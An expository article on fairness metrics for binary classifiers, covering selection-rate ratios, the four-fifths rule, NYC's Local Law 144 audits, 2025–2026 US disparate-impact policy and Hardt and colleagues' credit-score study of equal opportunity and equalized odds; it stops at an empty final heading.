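# Linear Fairness Metrics for Classifiers: Statistical Rate, True Positive Rate Disparity and Their Additive Form

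## Classifiers, groups and the rates that are compared

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes. For example, a bank's model approves or refuses a loan, and a hiring tool passes an applicant on or turns them away. When the cases are people, it matters whether the rule treats groups of them alike, such as men and women or people of different races. Researchers in algorithmic fairness have proposed many metrics for measuring this. Most of them, called group fairness metrics, compute a rate for each group, such as the share of applicants who get the loan, and compare the results. Some of these metrics are linear, meaning that each group's rate is a sum in which every accepted person counts for a fixed amount. Several methods for building fair classifiers depend on this property.

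### The classifier and what it may see

Each person belongs to one of the groups $G_1, G_2, \dots, G_p$ and has features $X$ (such as income and work experience) and a true label $Y$ that is either 1 or 0. The classifier $f$ predicts $Y$, and $f = 1$ means that it accepts the person.

The "true" label $Y$ can record a fact or someone's opinion. In lending data, it usually records whether the borrower repaid. In a hiring example that Divol and Gaucher (2024) use in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, $Y$ is a recruiter's opinion of whether the candidate is qualified, which can reflect old biases. A "positive" label can also describe a bad outcome. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) point out in *Fairness Metrics* that $Y = 1$ may just as well mean that a parolee committed a new crime.

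All the rates are conditional probabilities. The expression $\Pr[f = 1 \mid G_i]$ is the share of the members of group $G_i$ whom the classifier accepts. Further conditions narrow the pool, so $\Pr[f = 1 \mid Y = 1, G_i]$ is the accepted share among the truly positive members of $G_i$. The base rate, $\Pr[Y = 1 \mid G_i]$, is the share of the group whose true label is positive, and it does not depend on the classifier.

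*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) distinguishes two kinds of classifier. One takes only the features, so two people with the same features get the same decision whatever their groups. This rules out disparate treatment in the narrow sense of deciding explicitly by group. The other also takes the group as an input, so it can apply different cut-offs to different groups. Divol and Gaucher call these two settings "unawareness" and "awareness". Unawareness is often unavoidable, because the law may forbid using the group or the group may be unknown when the decision is made.

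Hiding the group from a classifier does not make the groups' rates equal. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute this to redundant encodings, meaning that other features reveal the group. Another approach uses the group during training to bring the rates closer, but does not give it to the finished classifier. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, tested this on synthetic hiring data. Past hiring in these data depended only on work experience, which averaged 5 years for women and 11 for men. An ordinary classifier selected by experience and hired more men. The classifier trained with the group hired men and women at nearly equal rates, but it did so by using hair length, which was related to gender but irrelevant to the job. As a result, some short-haired women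 lost jobs that the ordinary classifier would have given them, and some long-haired men gained jobs.

The effect is not peculiar to this toy data. Divol and Gaucher proved, for two groups and under mild assumptions, that the best blind predictor whose predictions have the same distribution in both groups relies on an estimate of the person's group. Their theorem is about predicting a number, such as a salary; they credit the matching result for yes-or-no decisions to earlier work. Blindness can also reduce accuracy. Lipton and colleagues showed that a blind rule is at most as accurate as the best group-aware rule that selects the same share of each group.

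So far, $f$ has output only 0 or 1. A randomized classifier instead gives each person a probability of acceptance, and the decision is drawn at random with that probability. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, write it as a function $f(x, a)$ with values between 0 and 1, where $x$ is the person's features and $a$ the group. An ordinary classifier is the special case that uses only the values 0 and 1. A lender would have to justify deciding loans at random, but randomization is often only a mathematical device. Celis and colleagues use it in a proof, and their final classifier is deterministic. Sometimes, though, randomization is needed to meet the constraint. If many people share exactly the same features and group, a deterministic rule must accept all of them or none, and the selection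 rate that the constraint requires may lie in between.

### Two groups of a hundred

Suppose a lender's classifier evaluates 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 applicants would repay, so their true label is positive. The classifier accepts 48 of those 60 and 8 of the other 40.

| Group A | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 48 | 12 | 60 |
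| Truly negative | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

In group B only 30 would repay. The classifier accepts 18 of them and 14 of the other 70.

| Group B | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Truly negative | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The basic rates follow by division.

| Rate | In symbols | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
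| Base rate | $\Pr[Y=1 \mid G_i]$ | 60/100 = 0.60 | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| Selection rate | $\Pr[f=1 \mid G_i]$ | 56/100 = 0.56 | 32/100 = 0.32 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | $\Pr[f=1 \mid Y=1, G_i]$ | 48/60 = 0.80 | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | $\Pr[f=1 \mid Y=0, G_i]$ | 8/40 = 0.20 | 14/70 = 0.20 |
| Accuracy | $\Pr[f=Y \mid G_i]$ | 80/100 = 0.80 | 74/100 = 0.74 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | $\Pr[Y=1 \mid f=1, G_i]$ | 48/56 = 0.857 | 18/32 = 0.5625 |

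Equality in a given row usually has a name. Equal selection rates are called demographic parity, equal TPRs equal opportunity, and equal PPVs predictive parity. Equalized odds requires equality in two rows, TPR and FPR. The lender fails all four criteria, although its FPRs are equal. An applicant who would default has a one-in-five chance of getting the loan in either group, while an applicant who would repay has a four-in-five chance in group A and a three-in-five chance in group B.

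The rows are not independent of each other. A group's selection rate is its TPR times its base rate, plus its FPR times the rest:

$$0.56 = 0.80 \times 0.60 + 0.20 \times 0.40, \qquad 0.32 = 0.60 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.70.$$

If the lender raised group B's TPR to 0.80 and changed nothing else, B's selection rate would rise only to 0.38. This would close the TPR gap but leave most of the selection gap, because the base rates differ.

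The eight counts in these tables are enough to compute the metrics, regardless of how the classifier works or whether it saw the group. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious". An outsider can use them to check a secret credit score without knowing how it works. However, the metrics can't distinguish between two classifiers with the same eight counts, even if one uses work experience and the other uses hair length.

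Some of the rates in the table are sums in which each accepted person contributes a fixed amount, regardless of whom else the classifier accepts. Accepting one more person from group A, whoever it is, raises A's selection rate by 0.01. Accepting one more truly positive person from group B raises B's TPR by 1/30, while accepting a truly negative person leaves it unchanged. Accuracy is a constant plus such a sum. A classifier that rejected everyone in group A would be right about the 40 truly negative members, giving an accuracy of 0.40. Each truly positive person it then accepts adds 0.01 and each truly negative one subtracts 0.01, so A's accuracy is 0.40 + 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.80. (With a randomized classifier, each person contributes the fixed amount times the probability of acceptance.) PPV is not such a sum, because the effect of accepting one person depends on who else is accepted. Accepting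 one more truly positive person in group A raises PPV from 48/56 to 49/57, a gain of about 0.0025. If the classifier had so far accepted just two people, one truly positive and one truly negative, the same acceptance would have raised it from 1/2 to 2/3.

### Ratio or difference

The two common ways to compare the groups' rates are to divide the lower by the higher or to subtract the lower from the higher.

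| | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

When the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1, the difference is 0 and the choice between these measures does not matter, but when the rates are unequal it can matter a lot. The difference equals the higher rate times (1 − ratio). Since no rate exceeds 1, a ratio of at least $\tau$ means the difference is at most $1 - \tau$. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2020) makes this point and adds that a small difference does not guarantee a high ratio. If a classifier accepts nobody from one group and a tiny share of the other, the difference is tiny and the ratio is 0. For a job that hardly anyone gets, the difference can also be small when one group's chances are twice the other's. Selection rates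 of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by 0.01, as do rates of 0.56 and 0.55, but the ratios are 0.50 and 0.98.

The ratio depends on which outcome one counts. The lender rejects 0.44 of group A and 0.68 of group B, so the difference is still 0.24, but the ratio is 0.65 instead of 0.57. The change is larger with the TPR. The shares of good applicants whom the lender rejects are 0.20 and 0.40, which gives a ratio of 0.50, while the ratio of the TPRs is 0.75.

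Differences also fit better with sums, because one sum minus another is again a sum. Accepting a member of group A widens the selection gap by 0.01, and accepting a member of group B narrows it by 0.01. Zeng and colleagues define their disparities as differences and build their theory on weights like these. A ratio of two sums is not a sum, but a requirement such as "B's rate must be at least 0.8 times A's" can be rearranged into a requirement on a sum, namely that B's rate minus 0.8 times A's be at least zero.

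The sign of a disparity depends on the order of subtraction, which varies between papers. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the guide to a fairness software package, subtracts the lowest selection rate from the highest, so the lender gets 0.24. Celis and colleagues (2018) subtract the highest from the lowest, so the lender gets −0.24. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) subtracts the privileged group's TPR from the disadvantaged group's, which makes the lender's TPR disparity −0.20 if B is the disadvantaged group. Ratios also depend on the order of the groups. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) fixes in advance which group's rate is the numerator, and if it is A's, the lender's ratio of 0.57 becomes 1.75.

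Reporting both differences and ratios seems safer. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates eight domains and reports differences for all of them, along with the selection-rate ratio where it is available.

### Two meanings of "statistical rate"

Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* lists independence, group fairness, statistical parity and disparate impact as other names for demographic parity. The term "statistical rate" is more confusing because a single circle of authors uses it for two different things.

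In the 2018 paper by Celis and colleagues, a group's statistical rate is its selection rate, so the lender has two statistical rates, 0.56 and 0.32. Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, define the statistical rate as the smaller of the two ratios between the groups' selection rates, which gives the lender a single value of 0.57. Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2020), in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, also compare groups by ratio, but they apply the term to labels in a data set as well as to a classifier's decisions. For the lender's true labels, the statistical rate would be 0.30/0.60, or 0.50. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, use both meanings, the ratio in a footnote and the single group's rate in the discussion of a definition.

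A group's selection rate is the share of its members that the classifier accepts. The statistical rate is the lowest group selection rate divided by the highest. The lender's statistical rate is 0.57, well below the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule of US employment law.

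## Statistical rate and the four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold predates the study of algorithmic fairness. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in August 1978. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court held that the ban covers more than deliberate discrimination. Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither had much to do with the jobs. Lawyers call liability for such effects disparate-impact liability. The agencies needed a quick way to decide which hiring procedures to examine more closely.

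### How the agencies compute it

Under the EEOC's Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (EEOC, 2024), a group's selection rate is generally evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines, the employer calculates each group's selection rate, finds the highest, divides every group's rate by it, and looks for results below 0.8. If an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants, the last three groups' ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only the American Indian rate indicates adverse impact, since a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes.

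The four-fifths rule is about employment, but we can illustrate it by treating the lender's 200 applicants as job applicants. The lender's ratio of 0.57 is below 0.8, so the classifier fails. Four-fifths of group A's acceptance rate is 0.448, so to pass, the classifier would have to accept at least 45 members of group B instead of 32, or far fewer members of group A.

A procedure that fails the four-fifths rule can still be legal, but the Guidelines then require the employer to validate it, usually by showing that it predicts job performance or tests skills that the job needs. The EEOC calls the ratio a "rule of thumb" for drawing an initial inference, and lets other evidence override it whether the procedure passes or fails.

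The agencies give the example of an arrest-record check that passes the four-fifths rule but still has adverse impact. If the check disqualifies 10% of Hispanic and 4% of white applicants, the selection rates are 90% and 96%, and their ratio is 0.94. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and with national data the difference is not due to chance. A procedure can also fail the rule because of a single hire. An employer who hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 black applicants has a ratio of 0.75, but hiring one more black applicant in place of a white one would make the black rate higher, at 20% against 18.75%. The agencies would normally not act on numbers this small. They did not make statistical significance the main test, because with few hires even a large real difference often fails to reach significance.

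The agencies look first at the whole selection process, and if its "bottom line" passes, they usually take no action over its individual components. A biased screening model could therefore escape attention if the interviews that follow happen to even out the selection rates.

### From the Guidelines to a formula

Computer scientists arrived at the same comparison of selection rates through statistical independence. In *Building Classifiers with Independency Constraints*, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) wanted a classifier whose predictions do not depend on a sensitive attribute such as sex, even when the training labels do. *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (Calders and Verwer, 2010) measured the remaining dependence by subtracting the disadvantaged group's selection rate from the favored group's, so a difference of zero is demographic parity.

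*Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman, Friedler, Moeller and colleagues, 2015) instead uses the legal ratio, writing the 80% rule as a formula. It shows that if nobody can predict a person's group well from the other features, no classifier that uses only those features can have a large disparate impact. The proposed remedy is therefore to alter the features until the groups' distributions match, while keeping each person's rank within their group, and then train an ordinary classifier on the result.

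In later work, Celis and colleagues require the ratio to be at least $\tau$, a threshold that the user chooses, and apply the same requirement to rates other than the selection rate. In their paper on preprocessing, they treat the 80% rule as the case $\tau = 0.8$ and add that the right value depends on the application.

A developer who trains a model under the constraint $\tau = 0.8$ applies only the first step of the legal inquiry. The inquiry also covers whether the model predicts anything relevant to the job and whether another model would do as well with less disparate impact. Yet many efforts to build fair models refer to the ratio as a measure of compliance with anti-discrimination law, as Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe in *Limitations of the Four-Fifths Rule*.

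### What a selection rate is made of

Every accepted person is either truly positive or truly negative, so a group's selection rate splits into two parts:

$$\Pr[f=1 \mid G_i] = \Pr[f=1, Y=1 \mid G_i] + \Pr[f=1, Y=0 \mid G_i].$$

Each part is the size of a pool times the share of the pool that the classifier accepts. For the truly positive these are the base rate, written $b_i$, and the TPR. For the truly negative they are $1-b_i$ and the FPR. Hence

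$$\Pr[f=1 \mid G_i] = b_i \,\mathrm{TPR}_i + (1-b_i)\,\mathrm{FPR}_i.$$

For the lender, the two parts are the 48 and 8 accepted applicants in group A and the 18 and 14 in group B.

Now suppose the lender achieves equalized odds, so that both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

$$\text{selection gap} = (b_A - b_B)(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}).$$

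The gap in selection rates vanishes only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. A classifier whose TPR equals its FPR is useless because it accepts good and bad applicants at the same rate. With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups, the lender's gap would be 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The ratio of selection rates would be 0.38/0.56, or about 0.68, which still fails the four-fifths rule.

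A perfect predictor has an even lower ratio. Its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0, so each group's selection rate equals its base rate. As Garg and colleagues point out, demographic parity therefore rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. For the lender, the ratio would be 0.30/0.60 = 0.50, compared with 0.57 for its actual classifier. The actual classifier's ratio is higher because it accepts a fifth of the bad applicants in each group, and group B has more of them. Raising the perfect predictor's ratio to 0.8 with the fewest errors means accepting 18 members of group B who will default, which lowers accuracy over the 200 applicants from 100% to 91%.

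Even a perfect predictor of job performance can fail demographic parity. This is a serious objection to requiring classifiers to satisfy parity, but a weaker one to the four-fifths rule as the agencies wrote it. An employer whose perfect predictor failed the four-fifths ratio could validate the test and keep using it. The Guidelines would require a switch only if another procedure were about equally valid and had less adverse impact.

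### When the labels record past discrimination

A more basic reply is that a "perfect" predictor is perfect only at predicting the label, so if the label is a recruiter's opinion, the predictor just reproduces that opinion.

Suppose 60 of 100 people in each group are qualified for a job. Past recruiters judged group A correctly but marked half of group B's qualified candidates as unqualified, so the records show base rates of 0.60 and 0.30, the same as the lender's. A classifier that predicts the records perfectly has a TPR of 1 in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity, which compares those rates. However, its selection rates are 0.60 and 0.30, and their ratio of 0.50 reveals the problem because selection rates are calculated without using the labels.

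Accuracy is also misleading here. A classifier that accepted all 60 qualified members of group B would be right about them, but measured against the records it would appear to make 30 mistakes, for an accuracy of 70%. Some of the accuracy loss that researchers attribute to fairness constraints could come from biased records in this way. One of Calders and Verwer's three methods accounts for this by treating the label that a person would have had without discrimination as a hidden variable and estimating it from the data.

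The argument holds only if the true base rates are equal, which the data cannot show. They are equal in the example, so equal selection rates are the right target. If the true rates were 0.60 and 0.45, parity would overcorrect, and nothing in the records would distinguish the two cases. The argument is also weaker for the lender, whose label records whether the borrower repaid. Past discrimination may well have made some people poorer and less able to repay, but the label would still be correct. Someone who wants parity in that case has to defend it as a way of distributing loans rather than as a correction of the data.

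### Comparing people alike in a permitted feature

Conditional statistical parity is a milder version of parity that allows selection rates to differ where a legitimate feature accounts for the difference. It requires equal selection rates among people who share a value of that feature, such as income for a loan or a required license for a job. Celis and colleagues write the rate as $\Pr[f=1 \mid X \in S, G_i]$, where $S$ is the set of people with a given value of the feature. This is the selection rate within part of the group, and since the classifier does not affect who is in $S$, each person accepted from that part still adds a fixed amount to the rate.

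Suppose the lender refuses everyone below a minimum income, and that 70 members of group A and 40 members of group B are above it. The acceptance rates among those above the minimum are 56/70 and 32/40, both 0.80, so the conditional ratio is 1. The overall ratio is still 0.57, and the whole disparity comes from the minimum income.

That clears the lender only if the minimum is justified, which the conditional rate can't establish. Conditioning on income assumes that income is a fair basis for refusal. Conditioning on enough features will make almost any disparity disappear, particularly if some of them reveal the group, as hair length did in the synthetic hiring data. In *Griggs*, conditioning on a high-school education would have removed from the comparison the requirement that the plaintiffs were challenging. The choice of permitted features therefore needs its own justification, preferably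 given before anyone sees the results.

### Passing by careless selection

Demographic parity constrains how many people a classifier accepts from each group but not which ones. Dwork, Hardt, Pitassi and colleagues (2012) showed in *Fairness Through Awareness* how someone could exploit this. A lender could accept 56 people from each group, choosing carefully in group A and at random in group B. The ratio of acceptance rates would be 1, but about 39 of the 56 borrowers from group B would default, a rate of 70%, compared with 14% in group A. The lender could then use group B's record as a pretext for refusing its members in the future.

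Hardt and colleagues noted that this can happen without bad intentions when there is little training data about the smaller group, since a model that cannot separate good applicants from bad ones in that group will select them more or less at random. They proposed equal opportunity as a replacement. The lender here would fail that criterion because its TPR is 0.80 in group A and about 0.56 in group B.

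Defenders of parity can answer that the constraint does not require careless selection. A lender who maximizes accuracy while keeping selection rates equal will accept the applicants most likely to repay in each group, because any other choice costs money. This is a good answer when the lender has good data on both groups, but a lender with poor data on group B can try its best and still choose poorly within that group. An auditor who sees only the selection rates will miss this.

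### Groups within groups

A classifier can also satisfy parity for every listed group but violate it badly for combinations of those groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu, 2018) calls this "fairness gerrymandering". In its example, the population is divided evenly by race and sex, and a classifier accepts every black man and white woman but no black women or white men. It therefore accepts half of each race and half of each sex.

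Less extreme patterns would be hard to notice. Take 100 applicants of each kind and let the classifier accept as follows.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| White | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Both | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

The ratio is 1 by race and 1 by sex. Between black women and black men it is 0.60.

The Guidelines do not require employers to look for this. Asked about black and white men and women, the EEOC reasoned that neutral procedures free of impact on any race or sex are unlikely to have an impact on a subgroup. The table shows that such an impact is possible but not how often it occurs, so it does not contradict the EEOC's reasoning.

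Computing a ratio for every subgroup is difficult because the number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 full combinations, many of which will contain too few people for a reliable rate. Kearns and colleagues limited the check to subgroups that a simple rule can describe, and gave less weight to disparities in small subgroups. They proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is still computationally hard in the worst case, although heuristic methods worked in their experiments.

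### Impact ratios in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to publish the ratio for automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions in hiring and promotion. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists the main duties: an annual independent bias audit, public posting of the results, and notice to candidates that the employer uses such a tool.

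Under the city's rules, the posting must include the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each category. An impact ratio is the category's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category. If the lender's classifier were a hiring tool, the posting would show 1.00 for group A and 0.57 for group B. The auditor must compute the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which would reveal the 0.60 in the table above. The auditor may leave out a category with less than 2% of the data.

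When a tool produces a score and leaves the cut-off to the employer, as many do, the auditor uses a "scoring rate", the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can be a poor guide to actual hiring. If 62 of 100 people in group A and 38 of 100 in group B score above the median, the published ratio is 0.61. An employer who interviews only the top 20 might find 17 from group A and 3 from group B, a ratio of 0.18.

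The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may post a ratio of 0.57 and keep using the tool. However, the posted ratio could help a rejected applicant who sues under another law.

Few employers have posted audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some may not use such tools, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. An outsider can't distinguish between these cases, which is why the study's title uses the term "null compliance".

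The city had similar trouble. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, while the department had found one. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department struggled most with employers who disclosed no use of AI or posted no audit. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

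### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate impact. As recently as May 2023, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how existing rules on adverse impact apply to selection tools that use AI. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money.

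The Guidelines themselves came under review next, when the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII was constitutional as the EEOC applied it. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that it was not in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on June 9, 2026. The Office argued that an employer who faces liability for unequal results alone will make decisions by race to avoid it, so the rules work as "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate".

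It did not discuss the four-fifths ratio as such. Its target was what follows when an employer fails the ratio. Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991, sets out three steps:

- The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
- The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
- The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

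The Office of Legal Counsel read each step in the employer's favor. In its view, plaintiffs must meet a strict standard for proving causation, aptitude tests and similar requirements are job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, and an alternative does not count if it is costlier or less effective. On this reading, the Guidelines' demand for validation studies is unlawful. The technical counterpart of the third step is the search for less discriminatory models, which are equally accurate classifiers with a smaller disparity.

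The Guidelines were still in effect on the day of the opinion, but agencies soon acted on the opinion. The OPM (2026), which manages federal personnel, deleted references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The change took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* (2026). Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. The EEOC planned to rescind its own part of the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

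The statute remains in force. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion leaves private suits and state-law claims in place, and courts are free to disagree with it. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistical disparities as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. Congress never wrote the four-fifths threshold into Title VII, so rescinding the Guidelines would remove the threshold the agencies use, but plaintiffs could still present selection rates in court.

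## True positive rate disparity and the credit score study

The lender's classifier accepts 80% of the group A applicants who would repay but only 60% of those in group B, a TPR disparity of 0.20. In 2016 Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity, which requires this disparity to be zero, and equalized odds, which also requires the groups to have equal FPRs.

### Why condition on the true label

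A perfect predictor always passes both tests, and an accurate classifier can't fail them badly. For example, if each group's TPR is at least 0.95, the disparity is at most 0.05. Greater accuracy therefore favors fairness under these tests, whereas it conflicts with demographic parity whenever base rates differ.

Hardt and colleagues also cared about who bears the burden of a lender's uncertainty. A lender with poor information about a small group may profit most by refusing nearly all of its members, including the good applicants. Equal opportunity requires the lender to accept the same share of good applicants from every group, and with poor information it will accept many bad ones along with them. The burden then shifts from the applicants to the lender, which, unlike them, can buy better data.

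This argument assumes that predictions can be improved for the groups in question, which seems to be true in credit. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used US credit score with a machine learning model and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers. Whether a fairness constraint would push lenders to adopt such a model is a separate question.

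Neither criterion shows why a disparity exists. Hardt and colleagues demonstrated this with two hypothetical cases. In one, the best score combines a person's financial record with a feature that only indicates their group, such as the language spoken at home, which looks like profiling. In the other, the chance of repaying depends only on wealth, the groups differ in wealth, and the best score is wealth itself. The joint statistics of label, group and score are identical in the two cases, so both scores violate equalized odds. Satisfying it in the wealth case requires adjusting people's scores by group, which amounts to affirmative action.

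### Adjusting a finished classifier

Hardt and colleagues leave the trained classifier unchanged and adjust only the final decision, using the classifier's output and the person's group. On a graph with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical, the lender's classifier is at (0.20, 0.80) for group A and (0.20, 0.60) for group B. Equal opportunity requires the two points to be at the same height, and equalized odds requires them to coincide.

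If the lender has only yes-or-no decisions, it can only overturn some of them at random. To raise group B's TPR to 0.80, it could accept half of B's rejected applicants. On average, that adds 6 who would repay and 28 who would default, and triples B's FPR to 0.60. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender could keep about 73% of its acceptances in group A and accept about 7% of the applicants it had rejected there. This moves A's point to B's, (0.20, 0.60), but nobody in group B is better off, and applicants in group A who would repay are worse off. The lender can't move B up to A's point because random reversals add no information about who will repay.

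The error rates and the expected loss are both weighted sums of the acceptance probabilities, so a linear program can find the set of reversals that minimizes expected loss. With two groups, the program has only four unknowns: for each group, the probability of accepting someone the classifier accepted and the probability of accepting someone it rejected.

With a score, the lender can do better by lowering group B's cut-off to accept the highest-scoring rejected applicants. Suppose that 6 of the next 16 would repay and 10 would default. Accepting them also raises B's TPR to 0.80, but raises the FPR only to 24/70, or 0.34.

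As the cut-off falls from the top of the scale to the bottom, a group's point traces the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The higher the curve, the better the score separates good applicants from bad ones. Equal opportunity requires a point at the same height on each group's curve, and the lender can achieve this with one fixed cut-off per group if the curves are continuous. Equalized odds requires a single point that both groups can reach, but the curves may meet only at their endpoints.

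The lender can solve this by randomizing. It sets two cut-offs for a group, accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and accepts those in between with a fixed probability. This gives a point on the straight line between two points of the curve, so the lender can deliberately do worse in a group than the score allows. The best equalized-odds classifier therefore performs only as well as the score does for the group it predicts worst.

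### The credit data

Hardt and colleagues measured the losses from applying the criteria using credit scores from a study that Congress had ordered for another purpose, the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). TransUnion, one of the three national credit-reporting agencies, supplied the records of 301,536 randomly chosen people as of June 30, 2003, and updated them as of December 31, 2004. The scores were TransUnion's TransRisk scores, which Hardt and colleagues treat as FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores.

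Data on race came from applications for Social Security cards, where the question is optional. Before 1981 the form offered only "white", "black" and "other", so the Federal Reserve had to estimate the answers that many earlier applicants would have given to the later, more detailed question. Hardt and colleagues used four groups. The Federal Reserve reported these figures for those groups, with scores rescaled to a 0 to 100 range.

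| Group | People | Mean score | Share in the lowest tenth of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white | 148,568 | 54.0 | 7.8% |
| Black | 21,368 | 25.6 | 30.1% |
| Hispanic | 16,950 | 38.2 | 15.1% |
| Asian | 8,820 | 54.8 | 5.7% |

The study counted a person as in default if any of their accounts went unpaid for 90 days or more during the next 18 to 24 months (the Federal Reserve used 18 months). This definition is much broader than default on a new loan. At a score of 620 on the 300 to 850 scale, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, about 18% of people defaulted on at least one account, while the chance of default on an individual new loan was about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broad definition because it shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly.

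They then assumed a lender that breaks even on people with an 18% chance of default. Such a lender loses about 4.6 times (82/18) as much on a loan that defaults as it earns on one that is repaid. The profit figures are calculated from this assumption, not taken from any bank's accounts.

### Five lending policies

Hardt and colleagues calculated the most profitable cut-offs under five policies.

| Policy | Cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
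|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per group, no fairness constraint | 100% |
| Race blind | The same for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, equal TPRs | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per group with randomization, equal TPRs and FPRs | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per group, equal selection rates | 69.8% |

The race-blind policy gave up almost no profit, but among people who would not default, it made black people much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed this disparity. Equal opportunity removed the disparity and gave up 7.2% of the profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity gave up.

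Equalized odds cost the lender 19.8% of its maximum profit. The scores predicted default best for white people, and under equalized odds the lender could not benefit from that extra accuracy. It also lent more cautiously, so good borrowers in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan. Under equal opportunity, the lender could still use its better information about white applicants, but it accepted more minority applicants who would default. Those applicants would get loans, but defaulting would damage their credit.

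These costs are for a fixed score. Hardt and colleagues worked from each group's score distribution and its default rate at each score, so they could only change the cut-offs. A lender that could also improve the score for the groups where it predicts default badly would lose less.

### Where equal opportunity and demographic parity part

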